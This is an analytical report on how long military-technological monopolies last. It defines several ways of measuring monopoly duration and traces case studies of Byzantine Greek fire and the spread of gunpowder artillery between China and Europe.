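# How Long Military-Technological Monopolies Last

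## What counts as a monopoly and how its length is measured

A military-technological monopoly is a period in which only one state can field a given military capability. The capability may be a weapon, like the atomic bomb that only the United States had in 1945, or a way of fighting. *The Promise and Surprising Peril of Military Innovation* (Kuo, 2021) quotes the political scientist Robert Gilpin on how innovation can give a society a "monopoly of superior armament or technique" and make it cheaper to extend its rule. *Military Innovation on the Global Stage* (Overy, 2024) describes a pattern that has recurred for millennia, in which one state gains an advantage from a better weapon or method until its rivals acquire it too.

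A monopoly can lose its value through diffusion, which is the spread of a technology, and of the ways of using it, from one state to others. Imitation ends a monopoly when a rival acquires the same capability. A monopoly can also lose its value to a countermeasure, which is a weapon, tactic or defense that makes the capability less useful without copying it.

How long a military-technological advantage lasts matters to anyone who pays for it. Brow (2017), in *The Temporal Limits of Technological Advantage*, asked this about the Pentagon's "third offset" strategy, a plan to keep the American edge through robotics, directed energy and similar technologies, at a cost of at least $18 billion in its first five years. Duration can also affect whether states fight. Bas and Coe (2011), in *Arms Diffusion and War*, model a state that has a new weapon and fears that a rival will get it. In their model,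 war is more likely when the resulting shift in power would be large, probable and lasting.

People who forecast artificial intelligence have the same problem. Jake Sullivan, the former US national security adviser, put the American lead over China in frontier AI at about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). Kyle Dotterrer, an Army researcher writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, thinks that is short, because rivals in earlier technology races needed years or decades to replicate a discovery and in AI they need months or weeks. Checking a claim like that requires a base rate, meaning how often, or for how long, something happened in comparable past cases.

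Without a base rate, officials have to guess how long a monopoly will last, and they have tended to overestimate. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* (Lin 2026) describes the "fallacy of the last move," the belief that one new weapon will give a permanent and decisive advantage. Its main example is MIRV, the multiple independently targetable reentry vehicle, which lets a single missile strike several widely separated targets. When the United States deployed it in the early 1970s, policymakers assumed that nobody would match American miniaturization for a generation. The Soviet Union soon had MIRVs too, on missiles that could lift more warheads than the American ones. Lin suspects wishful thinking, since the policymakers badly wanted their estimate to be true. A list of past durations won't prevent wishful thinking, but skeptics can use it to challenge such estimates.

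### Leads, devices and systems

A state has a lead rather than a monopoly when its rivals also have the capability, but in a worse version or in smaller numbers. Sullivan's six months is a lead, because China also builds advanced AI models.

The length of a monopoly is separate from the size of the advantage it gives, so even a long monopoly can be worth little. In 1944 only Germany had a long-range ballistic missile, the V-2, which could do things that no ordinary weapon could. But Lin argues that the V-2 and Germany's other "wonder weapons" took so much money and labor from proven arms that their gains did not make up for the loss.

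Identifying a monopoly also depends on whether one counts a device or the working system built around it. In the case of radar, the German physicist Heinrich Hertz discovered the reflection of radio waves in the 1880s, and a German inventor built the first practical radar in 1904. By the 1930s Germany had, in Brow's assessment, the stronger science and industry. Britain nevertheless got the advantage in 1940, because it had joined its radar stations to fighter squadrons through a single command network, the Dowding system. The monopoly was British if it is dated by this working air-defense system, although dating it by the device would point to Germany.

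Krepinevich (1994), in *Cavalry to Computer*, defines a military revolution as needing new technology, systems built from it, new operational concepts and a changed organization, with none of these enough alone. One of his examples is the English longbow, a six-foot yew bow that was no secret. England's advantage lay in a pool of archers, formed over decades of war against the Scots and Welsh, and in tactics that combined them with dismounted men-at-arms. The English showed what this could do against France at Crécy in 1346, yet France failed to exploit the change until late in the fifteenth century.

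Two states can also build the same device and get different results from it. Both Britain and Germany created armored forces before the Second World War, so counting tanks would not have shown a German monopoly. Kuo contrasts the German army, which mechanized its existing practice of using infantry, artillery and other arms together, with British armored brigades, which consisted almost entirely of tanks and expected little help from other arms. The British brigades did badly in the desert fighting of 1941 and 1942.

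American officials had the same difficulty with MIRVs. According to an official U.S. Department of Defense history, Henry Kissinger asked at one meeting whether the United States could let the Soviets have more launchers in exchange for an American advantage in launchers with MIRVs. James Schlesinger, then secretary of defense, rejected the idea. He said a lead in MIRVs did not matter if American missiles lacked accuracy and throw weight, the payload a missile can carry.

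### Four clocks

The length of a monopoly depends on how the capability is defined and on when counting starts and stops. Writers commonly use four intervals, often without saying which, and these can produce very different lengths for the same weapon.

In an invented case, Northland successfully tests a guided anti-ship missile in 1950, and its rival Southland tests one in 1952. Northland's first missile battery enters service in 1953 and Southland's in 1959, but Southland's missiles are few and unreliable until 1968. Northland sinks ships with its missile in a small war in 1956, and by 1960 Southland's fleet carries jammers that make most of the missiles miss.

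| Clock | Starts | Stops | Northland's missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration lag | Innovator's first successful test | Rival's first successful test of the same thing | 2 years (1950–1952) |
| Fielding lag | Innovator's first operational unit | Rival's first operational unit | 6 years (1953–1959) |
| Parity lag | Innovator's first operational unit | Rival has comparable quality in useful numbers | 15 years (1953–1968) |
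| Neutralization lag | First effective use | A countermeasure removes most of the advantage | 4 years (1956–1960) |

The same dates support both the statement that Northland's monopoly lasted two years and the statement that its superiority lasted fifteen. Counting from Northland's first test to Southland's parity would give eighteen years, but that figure would not be comparable with any other. Jammers had removed most of the missile's value by 1960, so for the last eight years of the fifteen-year parity lag, Northland led in a weapon that was of little use.

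The demonstration lag and the fielding lag are easier to measure because the dates of tests and first units are usually recorded. The parity lag and the neutralization lag require judgment about what counts as "comparable" and "most," and two careful people can differ by years. Some lags never start. The hydrogen bomb, for example, has no neutralization lag because no state has used one in war. The fielding lag can also be negative, if a rival tests second but fields first.

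Secrecy makes the demonstration lag in particular hard to interpret. The lag is counted from the first test even if that test is secret, but a rival that has not heard of the test has no reason to hurry. Brow reports that Britain guarded its coastal radar chain so closely that the head of German air force intelligence never mentioned it as a threat before the Battle of Britain. A long demonstration lag can therefore mean either that the rival could not build the technology or that it did not know the technology existed.

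Real estimates, like the invented ones, differ depending on what counts as the end of a monopoly. Time's *Arming to Disarm in the Age of Detente* reports that in the 1970s, after Soviet MIRV tests had come sooner than Washington expected, Schlesinger did not think the Soviets would finish developing the technology before 1976 or match the American inventory before the mid-1980s. These forecasts put the end of the American advantage at two points roughly a decade apart.

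Sullivan's six-month figure doesn't fit neatly into any of the four measures, but it is probably closest to a demonstration lag because it compares the development of models, not their use by armed forces. Dotterrer relies on this distinction when he argues at the Modern War Institute that if ideas cross borders in weeks, the advantage goes to whoever fields them fastest. He writes that a model that runs well in a Virginia data center is no use to a ship that cannot run it. A short demonstration lag in AI can therefore coexist with a long fielding lag, which could favor either country.

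### Who counts as a rival

All four clocks measure a lead over a rival, and the choice of rival can change the measured length more than the choice of clock. Military Strategy Magazine quotes Hilaire Belloc's line about an early machine gun: "Whatever happens, we have got the Maxim, and they have not." "They" were the people Europeans were colonizing, and the advantage over them lasted for decades. The European powers were all buying machine guns, so none had much of a monopoly over the others.

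Brow makes the same distinction for the present day. An edge over a terrorist group or a poor state is easier to get and lasts longer than an edge over a near-peer, a state with similar ability to develop technology. The United States designed stealth aircraft to get through Soviet air defenses and then used them against Iraq and Serbia. Neither country had any prospect of building one, so the fact that they didn't is almost no evidence of how long a near-peer would have taken.

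So the rival has to be a peer, meaning a state with both a reason to match the innovator and a realistic chance of doing so. Where to draw that line is not obvious. Brow uses an index that combines military personnel, military spending, iron and steel output, energy use and population, and concludes that states with roughly equal scores compete in technology while states far behind cede the edge. Krepinevich's essay in The National Interest has two awkward cases for any rule of this kind. Japan built a first-rate naval air force between the world wars on less than a fifth of America's national product. The Soviet Union, with much of its best territory in ruins, built a nuclear strike force to rival the American one, and did it fairly quickly. Neither could keep up the pace indefinitely against a richer opponent, Krepinevich adds, but both would have stopped a fielding clock. A poor state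 that has decided to concentrate on one weapon can be a peer in that weapon. (Michael Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, which explains diffusion by what an innovation demands in money and reorganization, is one attempt to say which states those will be.)

If an ally acquires the weapon, the monopoly has strictly ended, but the innovator may have lost nothing it cares about. This report therefore counts a monopoly as lasting until a rival has the capability, even if an ally gets it first.

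### The sample

Cases collected from memory will overrepresent long monopolies, because some technologies are famous for how long their advantage lasted, and a weapon that the enemy copied within a season is much less likely to have a book about it. Brow studied early-warning radar, atomic weapons and stealth, and acknowledges that stealth was attractive mainly for its "longevity as an advantage." That is a sensible way to choose an interesting case, but cases chosen this way give a poor estimate of how long monopolies last on average.

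Failures are also missing from the research. Kuo cites a review by Adam Grissom, which found that "only reforms that produce greater military effectiveness are studied as innovations." Kuo knew of only two published political science studies that theorize about innovation doing harm. Yet there have been many failures. An essay in War on the Rocks lists the US Navy's flying aircraft carriers of the 1930s, fighters meant to be carried by bombers, nuclear-powered bombers, and the "Caspian Sea monster," a huge Soviet craft that skimmed the water. More recently, by Lin's account, the US Navy spent about $500 million over fifteen years on an electromagnetic rail gun before canceling it in 2021.

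Leaving out failures could make monopolies look shorter than they were, because rivals have little reason to copy a weapon that does not work. The Soviet Union could have remained the only country with a sea monster indefinitely, and including many such machines in the sample would raise the average duration. The omission clearly distorts forecasts, since a forecaster looking at a new technology does not yet know whether it will succeed. Lin quotes Sheila Widnall, a former secretary of the US Air Force, who listed the atomic bomb, the satellite, the jet engine, stealth and the microchip as innovations that had revolutionized military thinking, and thought it possible that the airborne laser was "in this league." The airborne laser was a missile-killing beam on a modified 747, and the program ended in 2011 without a deployed weapon. A base rate drawn only from Widnall's other examples would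 estimate how long an advantage lasts once it has turned out to be real.

The full length of some monopolies is unknown. Statisticians call a case censored when observation stops before the event happens, as when a medical study closes with some of its patients still alive. A monopoly is censored if it is still running or if it ended for an unrelated reason. Stealth is partly censored, because the United States designed it for use against the Soviet Union, which collapsed in 1991 before the two countries ever met in combat. Brow therefore calls the supposed advantage over the Soviets "merely speculative."

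Monopolies that have not yet ended, called censored cases, make the average length too short whether they are left out or counted as ending today. Suppose four monopolies lasted 3, 4, 5 and 8 years, and a fifth has run for 30 years and continues. Leaving out the fifth gives an average of 5 years. Counting it as ending today gives 10, which is only a minimum because the average rises with every year the monopoly continues. The median of all five is 5 years however long the fifth lasts, so the median is safer to report for a small sample with one or two open-ended cases.

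Finally, the cases are not independent. The Soviet Union was the chief rival in jet engines, atomic and hydrogen bombs, quiet submarines, stealth aircraft and precision-guided weapons, and it tried to catch up in much the same way each time. It had agents inside the American atomic bomb project, and later in the Cold War it stole so much Western technology that, in the CIA's view as Brow reports it, it could spend less on its own research. The durations therefore largely reflect how well one determined copyist did, and are a weaker guide to how a rival with worse spies or better laboratories would have done. The Soviet collapse also interrupted the contests over stealth aircraft and precision-guided weapons at the same moment, so the long American advantages in these two fields are closer to one observation than two.

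## Greek fire: a secret kept for centuries

Greek fire was a burning liquid that Byzantine warships sprayed at enemy ships from the 670s until at least the twelfth century. (The Byzantine Empire was the eastern half of the Roman Empire and outlived the western half by nearly a thousand years.) The liquid stuck to whatever it hit and kept burning on water. Crusaders named it Greek fire; the Byzantines called it sea fire, liquid fire or Roman fire. They hid the recipe so well that nobody today knows it. Greek fire is the oldest of the eight cases and may be the longest monopoly, though that depends heavily on whether Arab fleets had the same weapon in the ninth century.

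### A pump, a ship and a crew

Fire weapons were old by then. At Delium in Greece in 424 BC, attackers burned out a fortified position with a hollow beam that carried air from a bellows to a cauldron of coals, sulfur and pitch. The Byzantine advance was to spray burning liquid from a ship.

Historians mostly agree that the main ingredient of Greek fire was petroleum. Haldon (2006), in *‘Greek fire’ revisited*, calls Greek fire a petroleum-based weapon with no connection to gunpowder. The Byzantines could collect crude oil where it seeped out of the ground around the Black Sea and the Caucasus, and they probably added pine resin to make it stickier.

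The apparatus is less certain, but *Naval Fire/Liquid Fire* (Kokoszko and Leszka, 2012) describes the usual reconstruction. In this reconstruction, the crew heated the oil in an airtight container over a small brazier and raised the pressure with a pump called a siphon (the Greek word could also mean just the tube). When they opened a valve, the liquid shot out through a bronze-covered nozzle on a swivel, and a flame at the mouth set it alight. Iron shields protected the operators. The main siphon usually sat in the bow of a dromon, a fast oared warship, and the crew could use it safely only in a calm sea with a favorable wind.

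In 2002 John Haldon, a historian of Byzantium, helped build such a machine with materials and methods of the period. *Alternatywna broń ogniowa epoki bizantyńskiej* (Suszczenia, 2023) reports that the heated mixture leaked through the porous metal. The builders also worried that fumes would reach an open flame and that the tank would explode, so they stopped heating the mixture. The finished machine burned crude oil mixed with wood resin and threw a flame of over 1,000°C up to 15 meters.

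The experiment proved that Byzantine craftsmen could have made a weapon like this, but not that they made this one. Haldon concedes that the word he took to mean a preheater could refer to the flame under the nozzle, and that nobody knows whether the Byzantines refined their oil. Another historian, Theodoros Korres, doubts that they used a pump at all and thinks they threw pots of burning material with catapults.

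### Kallinikos and the first use

The usual story of the invention comes from Theophanes, a monk who wrote a chronicle more than a century later. He credits Kallinikos, an architect from Heliopolis in Syria, who took refuge with the Byzantines and burned Arab ships with their crews aboard. But Theophanes also says the emperor fitted ships with siphons a year before Kallinikos first appears in the chronicle. Theophanes may have confused his dates, as he often did, or Kallinikos may have improved a weapon that already existed. Mansour, in an Arabic-language study of the Byzantine and Islamic sources, favors the second explanation because the Byzantines already knew the ingredients.

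The Arab siege of Constantinople from 674 to 678, the traditional setting for the first use of Greek fire, probably never happened. Theotokis (2022), in *Was Constantinople besieged in 674-78*, notes that the city's patriarch was sending letters to Rome in those years and that the Byzantines attacked the Syrian coast in 675 or 676, which would be unlikely if the capital were under blockade. Jankowiak, in *The first Arab siege of Constantinople*, moves the siege to 667–669. The burning of an Arab fleet is still credible, because several chroniclers report a Byzantine victory in 673 or 674, perhaps off Lycia in southern Anatolia, in which Greek fire destroyed the ships. A start date of about 673 could be wrong by a couple of years, which hardly matters for a monopoly measured in decades or centuries.

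The Byzantines used Greek fire again when an Arab fleet besieged Constantinople in 717–718. According to Theophanes, wind pushed some of the Arab ships back in the straits, and the emperor sent fireships after them.

### Divided knowledge

Emperors guarded the fire with legends and threats. In the tenth century Constantine VII told his son to refuse any foreigner who asked for it, and to explain that an angel had revealed it to Constantine the Great for Christians only. Anyone who gave it away was to lose his office and become an outcast. Constantine VII also warned that fire from heaven had consumed an official who took a bribe to hand some over, which amounts to an admission that someone had sold it.

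Threats could not prevent enemies from capturing siphons or the people who could work them, and there were many of both. The inventory for one tenth-century expedition to Crete, as Suszczenia cites it, adds up to 164 siphons on 68 ships, and every siphon needed operators.

In *Secrecy, technology, and war*, first published in 1992, Roland (2017) explains how the secret could survive the capture of men and equipment. He treats Greek fire as a system made up of the formula, the ships, the device for heating and pressurizing the liquid, the siphon and the trained operators. Operators and technicians each knew the secrets of only one component, so a captive could betray only that part, and a captured siphon did not show the enemy how to use it. George Kedrenos, an eleventh-century chronicler, gave a simpler explanation, that Kallinikos' descendants had kept the secret in the family ever since.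 Modern scholars find that implausible.

The Bulgars captured 36 siphons and a large supply of the liquid when they took the Black Sea port of Mesembria. Many accounts date this to 814, but Kokoszko and Leszka put it in November 812. The Bulgarian historian Georgi Nikolov has cautiously argued that the Bulgars learned the secret from this capture. Kokoszko and Leszka disagree, pointing out that the Bulgars would have needed to know how hot to make the liquid and at what pressure to open the valve. A captured operator might have taught them that without knowing the recipe, since the port probably stored only ready-mixed liquid. The Bulgars could have recognized the main ingredients by sight and smell, but not the proportions.

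All of this fits Roland's theory. But Kokoszko and Leszka also note that the Bulgars had no navy, and that the siphons were probably too cumbersome to use on land. The Bulgars' first possible use of Greek fire came at least 174 years later, at a siege where the source mentions torches, resin and unidentified fire-throwers. Without warships, the Bulgars were not a peer at sea in the terms used for the clocks, and they had little reason to master a naval flamethrower. Their failure to do so is therefore weak evidence of how well the secret was protected.

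The Arabs were well placed to copy Greek fire. In 827 Euphemios, a Byzantine naval commander in Sicily, defected to the Aghlabids, the Arab rulers of North Africa. According to Mansour, he gave them some of the liquid, and Arab forces also seized ships equipped to throw it. (Mansour dates the seizure to 827 in one place and to 835 in another.) The Arabs thus had a fleet, their own supplies of petroleum, working equipment and a senior officer willing to help. Keeping the secret from them by dividing the knowledge would have been a remarkable feat of security, and the main dispute about Greek fire is whether the Byzantines managed it.

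### What the Arab fleets had

Historians agree that Arab forces used petroleum as a weapon but disagree about whether they copied the siphon. Mansour reports that they threw naphtha, a light petroleum, at Byzantine ships during the siege of 717–718, and by the ninth century the Abbasid caliphs had special troops who threw burning oil from copper vessels. One school holds that the Arabs never copied the siphon and used catapults and grenades instead.

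The best-known evidence against that view comes from John Kaminiates, who was in Thessalonica, one of the empire's largest cities, when an Arab fleet under Leo of Tripoli stormed it in 904. He wrote his account as a prisoner. In the translation published by De Re Militari, the attackers lash their ships together in pairs, build towers on them and throw pots of fire from the top. They also blow fire "by means of air through tubes," and the defenders leap from the wall in panic.

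Kaminiates distinguished the tubes he saw from the pots. But his mention of air fits a bellows blowing flame, like the machine at Delium, at least as well as a pump squirting liquid. His account supports the claim that Arab ships could project fire through a tube in 904, but not the stronger claim that they had copied the Byzantine apparatus.

Christides, in *The Odyssey of the Andalusian Conquerors of Crete*, goes much further. He quotes the Andalusian historian Ibn Hayyan on a fleet of forty ships that sailed from Almería, twenty of them carrying Greek fire, and concludes that Arab warships were fully equipped with it by the tenth century. He calls Roland's essay a typical example of the mistaken belief that it stayed a Byzantine secret. He also describes a siphon for Greek fire as the main weapon of Arab warships around the turn of the ninth century, which would be before Euphemios defected.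 The quoted passage is good evidence that Arab fleets carried incendiaries in quantity, but it does not describe how they launched them, which is the point in dispute.

A Latin manuscript at Wolfenbüttel in Germany, which Kokoszko and Leszka date to the ninth century, describes a furnace in the bow of a ship, a copper vessel over the fire, and a bronze tube like a child's water squirter for spraying the enemy. Historians use it to reconstruct the Byzantine weapon, and it is one of only two texts that clearly mention heating the liquid. But the sailors it describes are Saracens, meaning Arabs. Either the writer confused the two navies, or the best surviving description of a siphon is of an Arab one.

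Scholars disagree partly because they read different languages. Christides, in *The Cycle of the Arab-Byzantine Struggle in Crete*, complains that Haldon analyzed the Byzantine sources in detail but left out Arabic ones that describe and even illustrate fire-throwers. Kokoszko and Leszka argue that even if the Arabs had the weapon, they would have used it far less effectively than the Byzantines. A later Arab historian, Ibn al-Athir, gives this some support, writing that a Byzantine army brought a fire-thrower to the siege of Dvin in Armenia in 927 and that no one could stand before it. That siege was on land, however, so it is weak evidence about fleets.

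The Arabs probably had some way of projecting fire from ships by 904, and perhaps several decades earlier. The evidence that their system matched the Byzantine one is much weaker.

### How the Byzantines lost it

Anna Komnene, a Byzantine princess and historian, describes her father's ships spraying fire through the mouths of gilded lions' heads at a fleet from Pisa in 1099. Greek fire was used at least as late as the 1180s, according to *Greek fire was the most devastating weapon in the Eastern Roman empire* (Charles and Anagnostou-Laoutides, 2026). But when the Fourth Crusade attacked Constantinople in 1203, the defenders improvised fireships, and no report confirms that they used Greek fire. Robert of Clari, a French crusader, writes that both sides threw it in 1204, the year the city fell, but Western writers used the name for any incendiary, so his account is weak evidence that the Byzantine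 weapon was used.

Historians offer three explanations for why the Byzantines stopped using Greek fire. The empire may have let its navy run down, leaving fewer ships to carry the weapon, lost control of regions that supplied the oil, or forgotten how to make it. Historians cannot tell from the surviving evidence which of these happened, and all three could easily have happened together. Haldon's replica used a light, runny crude found between the Black Sea and the Caspian. A recipe worked out for that oil might have failed with another, even if someone still had it in writing. Without fuel or ships, crews could not practice or train their successors.

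Much of the knowledge behind Greek fire was tacit, meaning that experienced people and teams held it and could not fully write it down. If Roland is right about how the Byzantines divided this knowledge, the division protected them from spies because an enemy had to capture every part of the system to use it. It would also have made the weapon fragile, since losing any one part would have left the Byzantines unable to use it.

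Secrecy had drawbacks long before that. By Mansour's account, the government reserved Greek fire for the central fleet until 726. It then had to arm the provincial fleets against the Arabs, but gave them only limited quantities for fear that they would rebel. The fear was reasonable, since provincial fleets did rebel in 727 and again under Thomas the Slav in the 820s. Both times the central fleet used Greek fire to defeat them. But the restrictions left the people guarding the coasts with less of the empire's best naval weapon. Kaminiates' account of Thessalonica in 904 lists pitch, firebrands and quicklime among the defenders' preparations and mentions no siphons on their side.

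Historians can only guess at the Byzantine recipe for Greek fire, but Arab writers recorded their own incendiary recipes. A surviving manual, written for Saladin in the twelfth century, gives instructions for a mixture of tar, naphtha, resin, sulfur and animal fats, including dolphin fat, that would float burning toward enemy ships.

### How long the monopoly lasted

The answer runs from a few decades to five centuries, depending on what a rival had to have.

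| What the rival must have | Event that ends the monopoly | Length from about 673 |
|---|---|---|
| Any petroleum weapon used against ships | Arab fleet throws naphtha, 717–718 | About 45 years |
| A siphon on warships, on Christides' dating | Arab fleets carry siphons, around 800 | About 125 years |
| Captured equipment and fuel, plus a fleet to use them | Euphemios defects, 827 | About 155 years |
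| Fire projected through tubes in battle | Siege of Thessalonica, 904 | About 230 years |
| Undisputed mastery of the whole Byzantine system | None before the last known use, around the 1180s | At least 500 years |

The first row gives the rival too much credit, since people had used petroleum in war before Kallinikos. The last is a censored case, because the Byzantines stopped using the weapon before any rival had clearly matched it. Five centuries is a reasonable estimate of how long they kept the recipe secret, but their monopoly on throwing fire from ships through a tube was probably shorter, between 125 and 230 years.

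The demonstration lag cannot be measured because no one recorded a test on either side. The fielding lag of 125 to 230 years has to be measured by first use in battle instead of the first operational unit. The parity lag is about 230 to 330 years if Christides is right about tenth-century Arab fleets; otherwise, it never ended.

The neutralization lag cannot be measured either. Arab crews learned to stay out of range and to protect their ships with felt or hides soaked in vinegar, but nobody knows when. Mansour finds no countermeasures in the Islamic sources before Saladin's dynasty, five centuries after the first use, but Christides cites an earlier scholar who thought that Arab soldiers had fireproof clothing on a campaign in Asia Minor in 802. Even a known date would apply only to the Arabs. In 941 a Byzantine flotilla used Greek fire to burn a much larger fleet of the Rus, raiders from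 the north who had no defense against it.

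## Gunpowder artillery: from China across Eurasia and back

Gunpowder is a mixture of saltpeter, sulfur and charcoal. It burns even in a closed tube because the saltpeter supplies the oxygen. Unlike the Byzantines, who hid the recipe for Greek fire, Chinese officials wrote down their formulas for gunpowder. The earliest known are in the *Wujing Zongyao*, a military manual of about 1044. Europeans had guns by 1326, and in the 1520s Portuguese ships brought guns to China that were better than the Chinese ones.

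Gunpowder, guns and siege guns spread separately. An army can have gunpowder for centuries without having guns (tubes that use powder to shoot a projectile), and it can have thousands of guns without having any that can knock down a wall.

### Three inventions, three sets of dates

The formulas of 1044 contain too little saltpeter for a strong explosion, and the manual recommends them for fire bombs and smoke bombs thrown by catapult. The oldest surviving copy dates from 1510, so a later editor could have changed the recipes. Joseph Needham, the historian of Chinese science, thought this copy reliable because its printers had traced it from an edition of 1231.

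The Song dynasty, which then ruled most of China, banned the sale of saltpeter and sulfur to foreigners in the 1060s and 1070s. Its most dangerous neighbors got gunpowder weapons anyway. The Jurchens, a people from Manchuria, captured the Song capital, Kaifeng, along with its workshops and craftsmen, in 1127, and by 1221 they were throwing iron-cased bombs into a Song city. In Europe, the English friar Roger Bacon described firecrackers in 1267, so gunpowder took more than two centuries to get there, but Europe was not a rival of the Song. Against the Jurchens, the Song monopoly lasted between 80 and 180 years.

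The gun grew out of the fire lance, a tube of gunpowder tied to a spear, which Chinese defenders used at the siege of De'an in 1132. The oldest confirmed surviving gun is a bronze hand cannon, 34 centimeters long, from Heilongjiang in northeastern China. It has no date on it, but archaeologists put it no later than 1288 because of the objects found with it and because armies fought nearby in 1287 and 1288. A gun from Shangdu, the Mongol summer capital, is more securely dated because it has an inscription with a date of 1298.

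European evidence of guns begins in 1326, when the government of Florence ordered metal cannon and iron balls. An English manuscript of about the same date shows a vase-shaped gun shooting a large arrow. The earliest solid evidence from China is about forty years older. The true gap could be longer if older Chinese guns have been lost, or shorter if older European ones have.

These early guns could kill people but did little to walls. But in 1377 Burgundian cannon threw stones of about 90 kilograms through the walls of Odruik, a castle near Calais, and by 1449–1450 the French king's artillery was helping him take one Norman town after another. In 1453 the Ottoman sultan Mehmed II battered the walls of Constantinople with huge guns called bombards. Orban, a Hungarian cannon founder, made the largest of them. He had first offered his services to the Byzantine emperor, who could not afford him.

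The Indian dates are less certain. The chronicler Firishta mentions guns in southern India in the 1360s, but he wrote around 1600 and may have applied a new word to older fire weapons. Indian armies certainly had cannon in the fifteenth century. Babur, founder of the Mughal Empire, employed an Ottoman gunner called Mustafa Rumi at the battle of Panipat in 1526. Babur's grandson Akbar took the great hill fortress of Chittor in 1568, after his men cast a very large mortar on the spot. But the first breaches came from mines they dug under the walls, so the siege does not show that Mughal guns could take such a fortress alone.

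### How it traveled

Nobody knows who carried gunpowder west. The Mongols are the obvious candidates, since they ruled from China to the Black Sea in the thirteenth century and took Chinese engineers to Persia in the 1250s. But historians have found no clear account of those engineers using gunpowder there. Tonio Andrade, a historian of Chinese warfare, also finds surprisingly little reliable evidence for guns in Iran before the late fourteenth century. There is none from Russia, which the Mongols dominated, before 1382. If Mongol armies had carried the gun west, the lands they ruled should have had it before Florence did.

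The Islamic world is a better candidate for the powder. Hasan al-Rammah, who wrote in Syria between about 1240 and 1280, gave full recipes and called saltpeter "Chinese snow." The Latin *Liber Ignium*, or Book of Fires, has four recipes for mixtures that resemble gunpowder, and it contains Arabic and Spanish words that the translator left in place. Most scholars think it was translated from Arabic in the late thirteenth century, perhaps through Spain. Scholars dispute whether Bacon had read it. The historian Iqtidar Alam Khan thinks Bacon drew on a separate tradition, because his formulas contain much less saltpeter.

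A recipe could have passed from one scholar to another in this way, but the *Liber Ignium* describes no gun. Somebody may have brought a gun, or a description of one, west along the trade routes. Friars and merchants made the journey, and Bacon knew the work of William of Rubruck, a friar who had visited the Mongol court in the 1250s. No surviving document records such a transfer, though a merchant who carried a hand cannon west would have left no trace.

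Some historians therefore suggest that Europeans had gunpowder and invented the gun themselves, which would explain why Europe apparently had guns before the Middle East did. But the gun developed in China through a long series of steps, from the fire lance to tubes that shot pellets along with the flame to metal barrels. The gun appears in Europe with no known precursors, as one would expect of an import.

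### The guns come back

The Portuguese fought fleets of the Ming dynasty (1368–1644) off China's southern coast in 1521 and 1522. The Ming captured some of their guns, light breech-loaders that fired faster because crews could swap in chambers already filled with powder. By 1524, workshops in Nanjing were making copies. A few Chinese officials may have known the design by 1519, but even if so, the Ming took only about five years to produce it in quantity.

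A heavier European gun arrived a century later, which the Ming called the red-barbarian cannon after the Dutch. *Ethnicizing Artillery Technology* (Chung 2025) describes how it set off an artillery race between the Ming and the Later Jin, a state that later Jurchens had founded in Manchuria in 1616. (They renamed themselves Manchus in 1635 and their state the Qing in 1636.) The cannon was between 1.7 and 3.7 meters long. Its makers followed fixed proportions. The bore was usually at least twenty times as long as it was wide, and the metal was thickest at the breech, where the explosion was strongest. A copy with the right outline but the wrong proportions could burst.

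The Ming got some of their first examples of these cannon from the wreck of the *Unicorn*, an East India Company ship, and sent several to Ningyuan, a new walled city on the road to Beijing. When Nurhaci, the founder of the Later Jin, attacked the city in 1626, the cannon smashed his men's shields and scaling ladders. It was the first time in eight years that the Ming had beaten off such an assault. Where they placed the guns also mattered. According to the historian Nicola Di Cosmo, whose account Chung follows, the Ming had earlier put their cannon in front of their cities, where Manchu heavy cavalry rode them down, but at Ningyuan they hauled them onto the walls.

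Nurhaci died eight months later. His son Hong Taiji failed to take Ningyuan in 1627, or nearby Jinzhou on the way home, so in 1629 he went around the defenses through Mongolia. He reached the walls of Beijing but could not supply a siege there. His troops held four cities inside the Great Wall until 1630, when the Ming used European-style cannon to retake one of them and he lost the rest.

The raid nevertheless brought Hong Taiji people who knew how to make the guns. Wang Tianxiang, a gunsmith captured at Yongping, one of the four cities, became a bondservant in a Manchu household, where his master could sell him. He and two assistants helped make the first Later Jin cannon of European type, which was completed on February 8, 1631, and weighed between 1.8 and 3 tonnes. Hong Taiji freed Wang and gave him a minor official post. Ding Qiming, another captive of the raid, rose two ranks for finding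 a team of smiths who could cast such guns. The Manchus had their first cannon of this type five years after Ningyuan, but only about a year after capturing the smiths.

Hong Taiji gave the guns to a new force of Chinese soldiers, later called the Hanjun, under a Chinese commander, Tong Yangxing. It had 3,608 officers and men and only 24 specialist gunners. That autumn it went to Dalinghe, a walled city that the Ming were rebuilding on the frontier. Hong Taiji had his army surround the city with a ditch and a wall rather than assault it, and used the guns against the small forts outside. At the largest fort, six European-style cannon and 54 older Chinese ones fired for three days and killed 57 of the nearly 600 defenders, and the rest surrendered. The city surrendered after 82 days, by which time people inside had begun to eat the dead.

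Court records credited the victory to the artillery. Chung is more cautious, and the details support him. The guns knocked down battlements and frightened garrisons, but they breached no walls, and the city fell because of hunger. The blockade also made the Ming cannon on the ramparts much less useful, because the attackers weren't trying to scale the walls.

In 1633 the Later Jin gained a trained artillery force from the Ming. Kong Youde and Geng Zhongming, officers in the Ming artillery corps at the port of Dengzhou, had mutinied and seized the city with more than twenty red-barbarian cannon. After the Ming drove them out, they offered their services to Hong Taiji. Kong claimed to have tens of thousands of armored troops, but a few weeks later he listed 3,643 soldiers and 448 sailors, still about as many men as the whole Hanjun.

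Gunners were valuable partly because they could train others, and Chinese officials in Hong Taiji's service used this to bargain. Two of them complained that the gunners from Yongping lacked food and clothing, and asked how such men would serve in the next war. Another, Ma Guangyuan, wanted to spread about 200 captured and defecting gunners through the Hanjun, where they would practice together in peacetime under officers who understood artillery. Hong Taiji did not adopt every proposal, but he transferred 1,580 Chinese bondservants from Manchu households to the Hanjun in 1633 and made the Hanjun his official artillery corps in 1634.

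Even so, the Hanjun failed to take the walled city of Songshan in 1639, and Hong Taiji accused its officers of going easy on fellow Chinese. Its guns did not succeed against walled cities until 1642, when Tashan and Xingshan both fell within days. It took the Manchus five years to make the cannon and another eleven to learn to take cities with it.

### Walls built for cannon

European engineers made siege guns less effective by redesigning fortress walls. Medieval walls were tall to stop ladders, but they were also thin, so guns could hit them easily and bring them down quickly. At Pisa in 1500, French and Florentine guns brought down a stretch of wall, but the attackers then faced a ditch and an earth rampart that the Pisans had built behind it. Over the next thirty years, Italian engineers developed such improvisations into the artillery fortress, or *trace italienne*. Its walls were low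 and thick, with earth behind them to absorb cannonballs. Arrow-shaped bastions stuck out from the corners so that guns on one could sweep the face of the next, leaving attackers no shelter at the foot of the wall.

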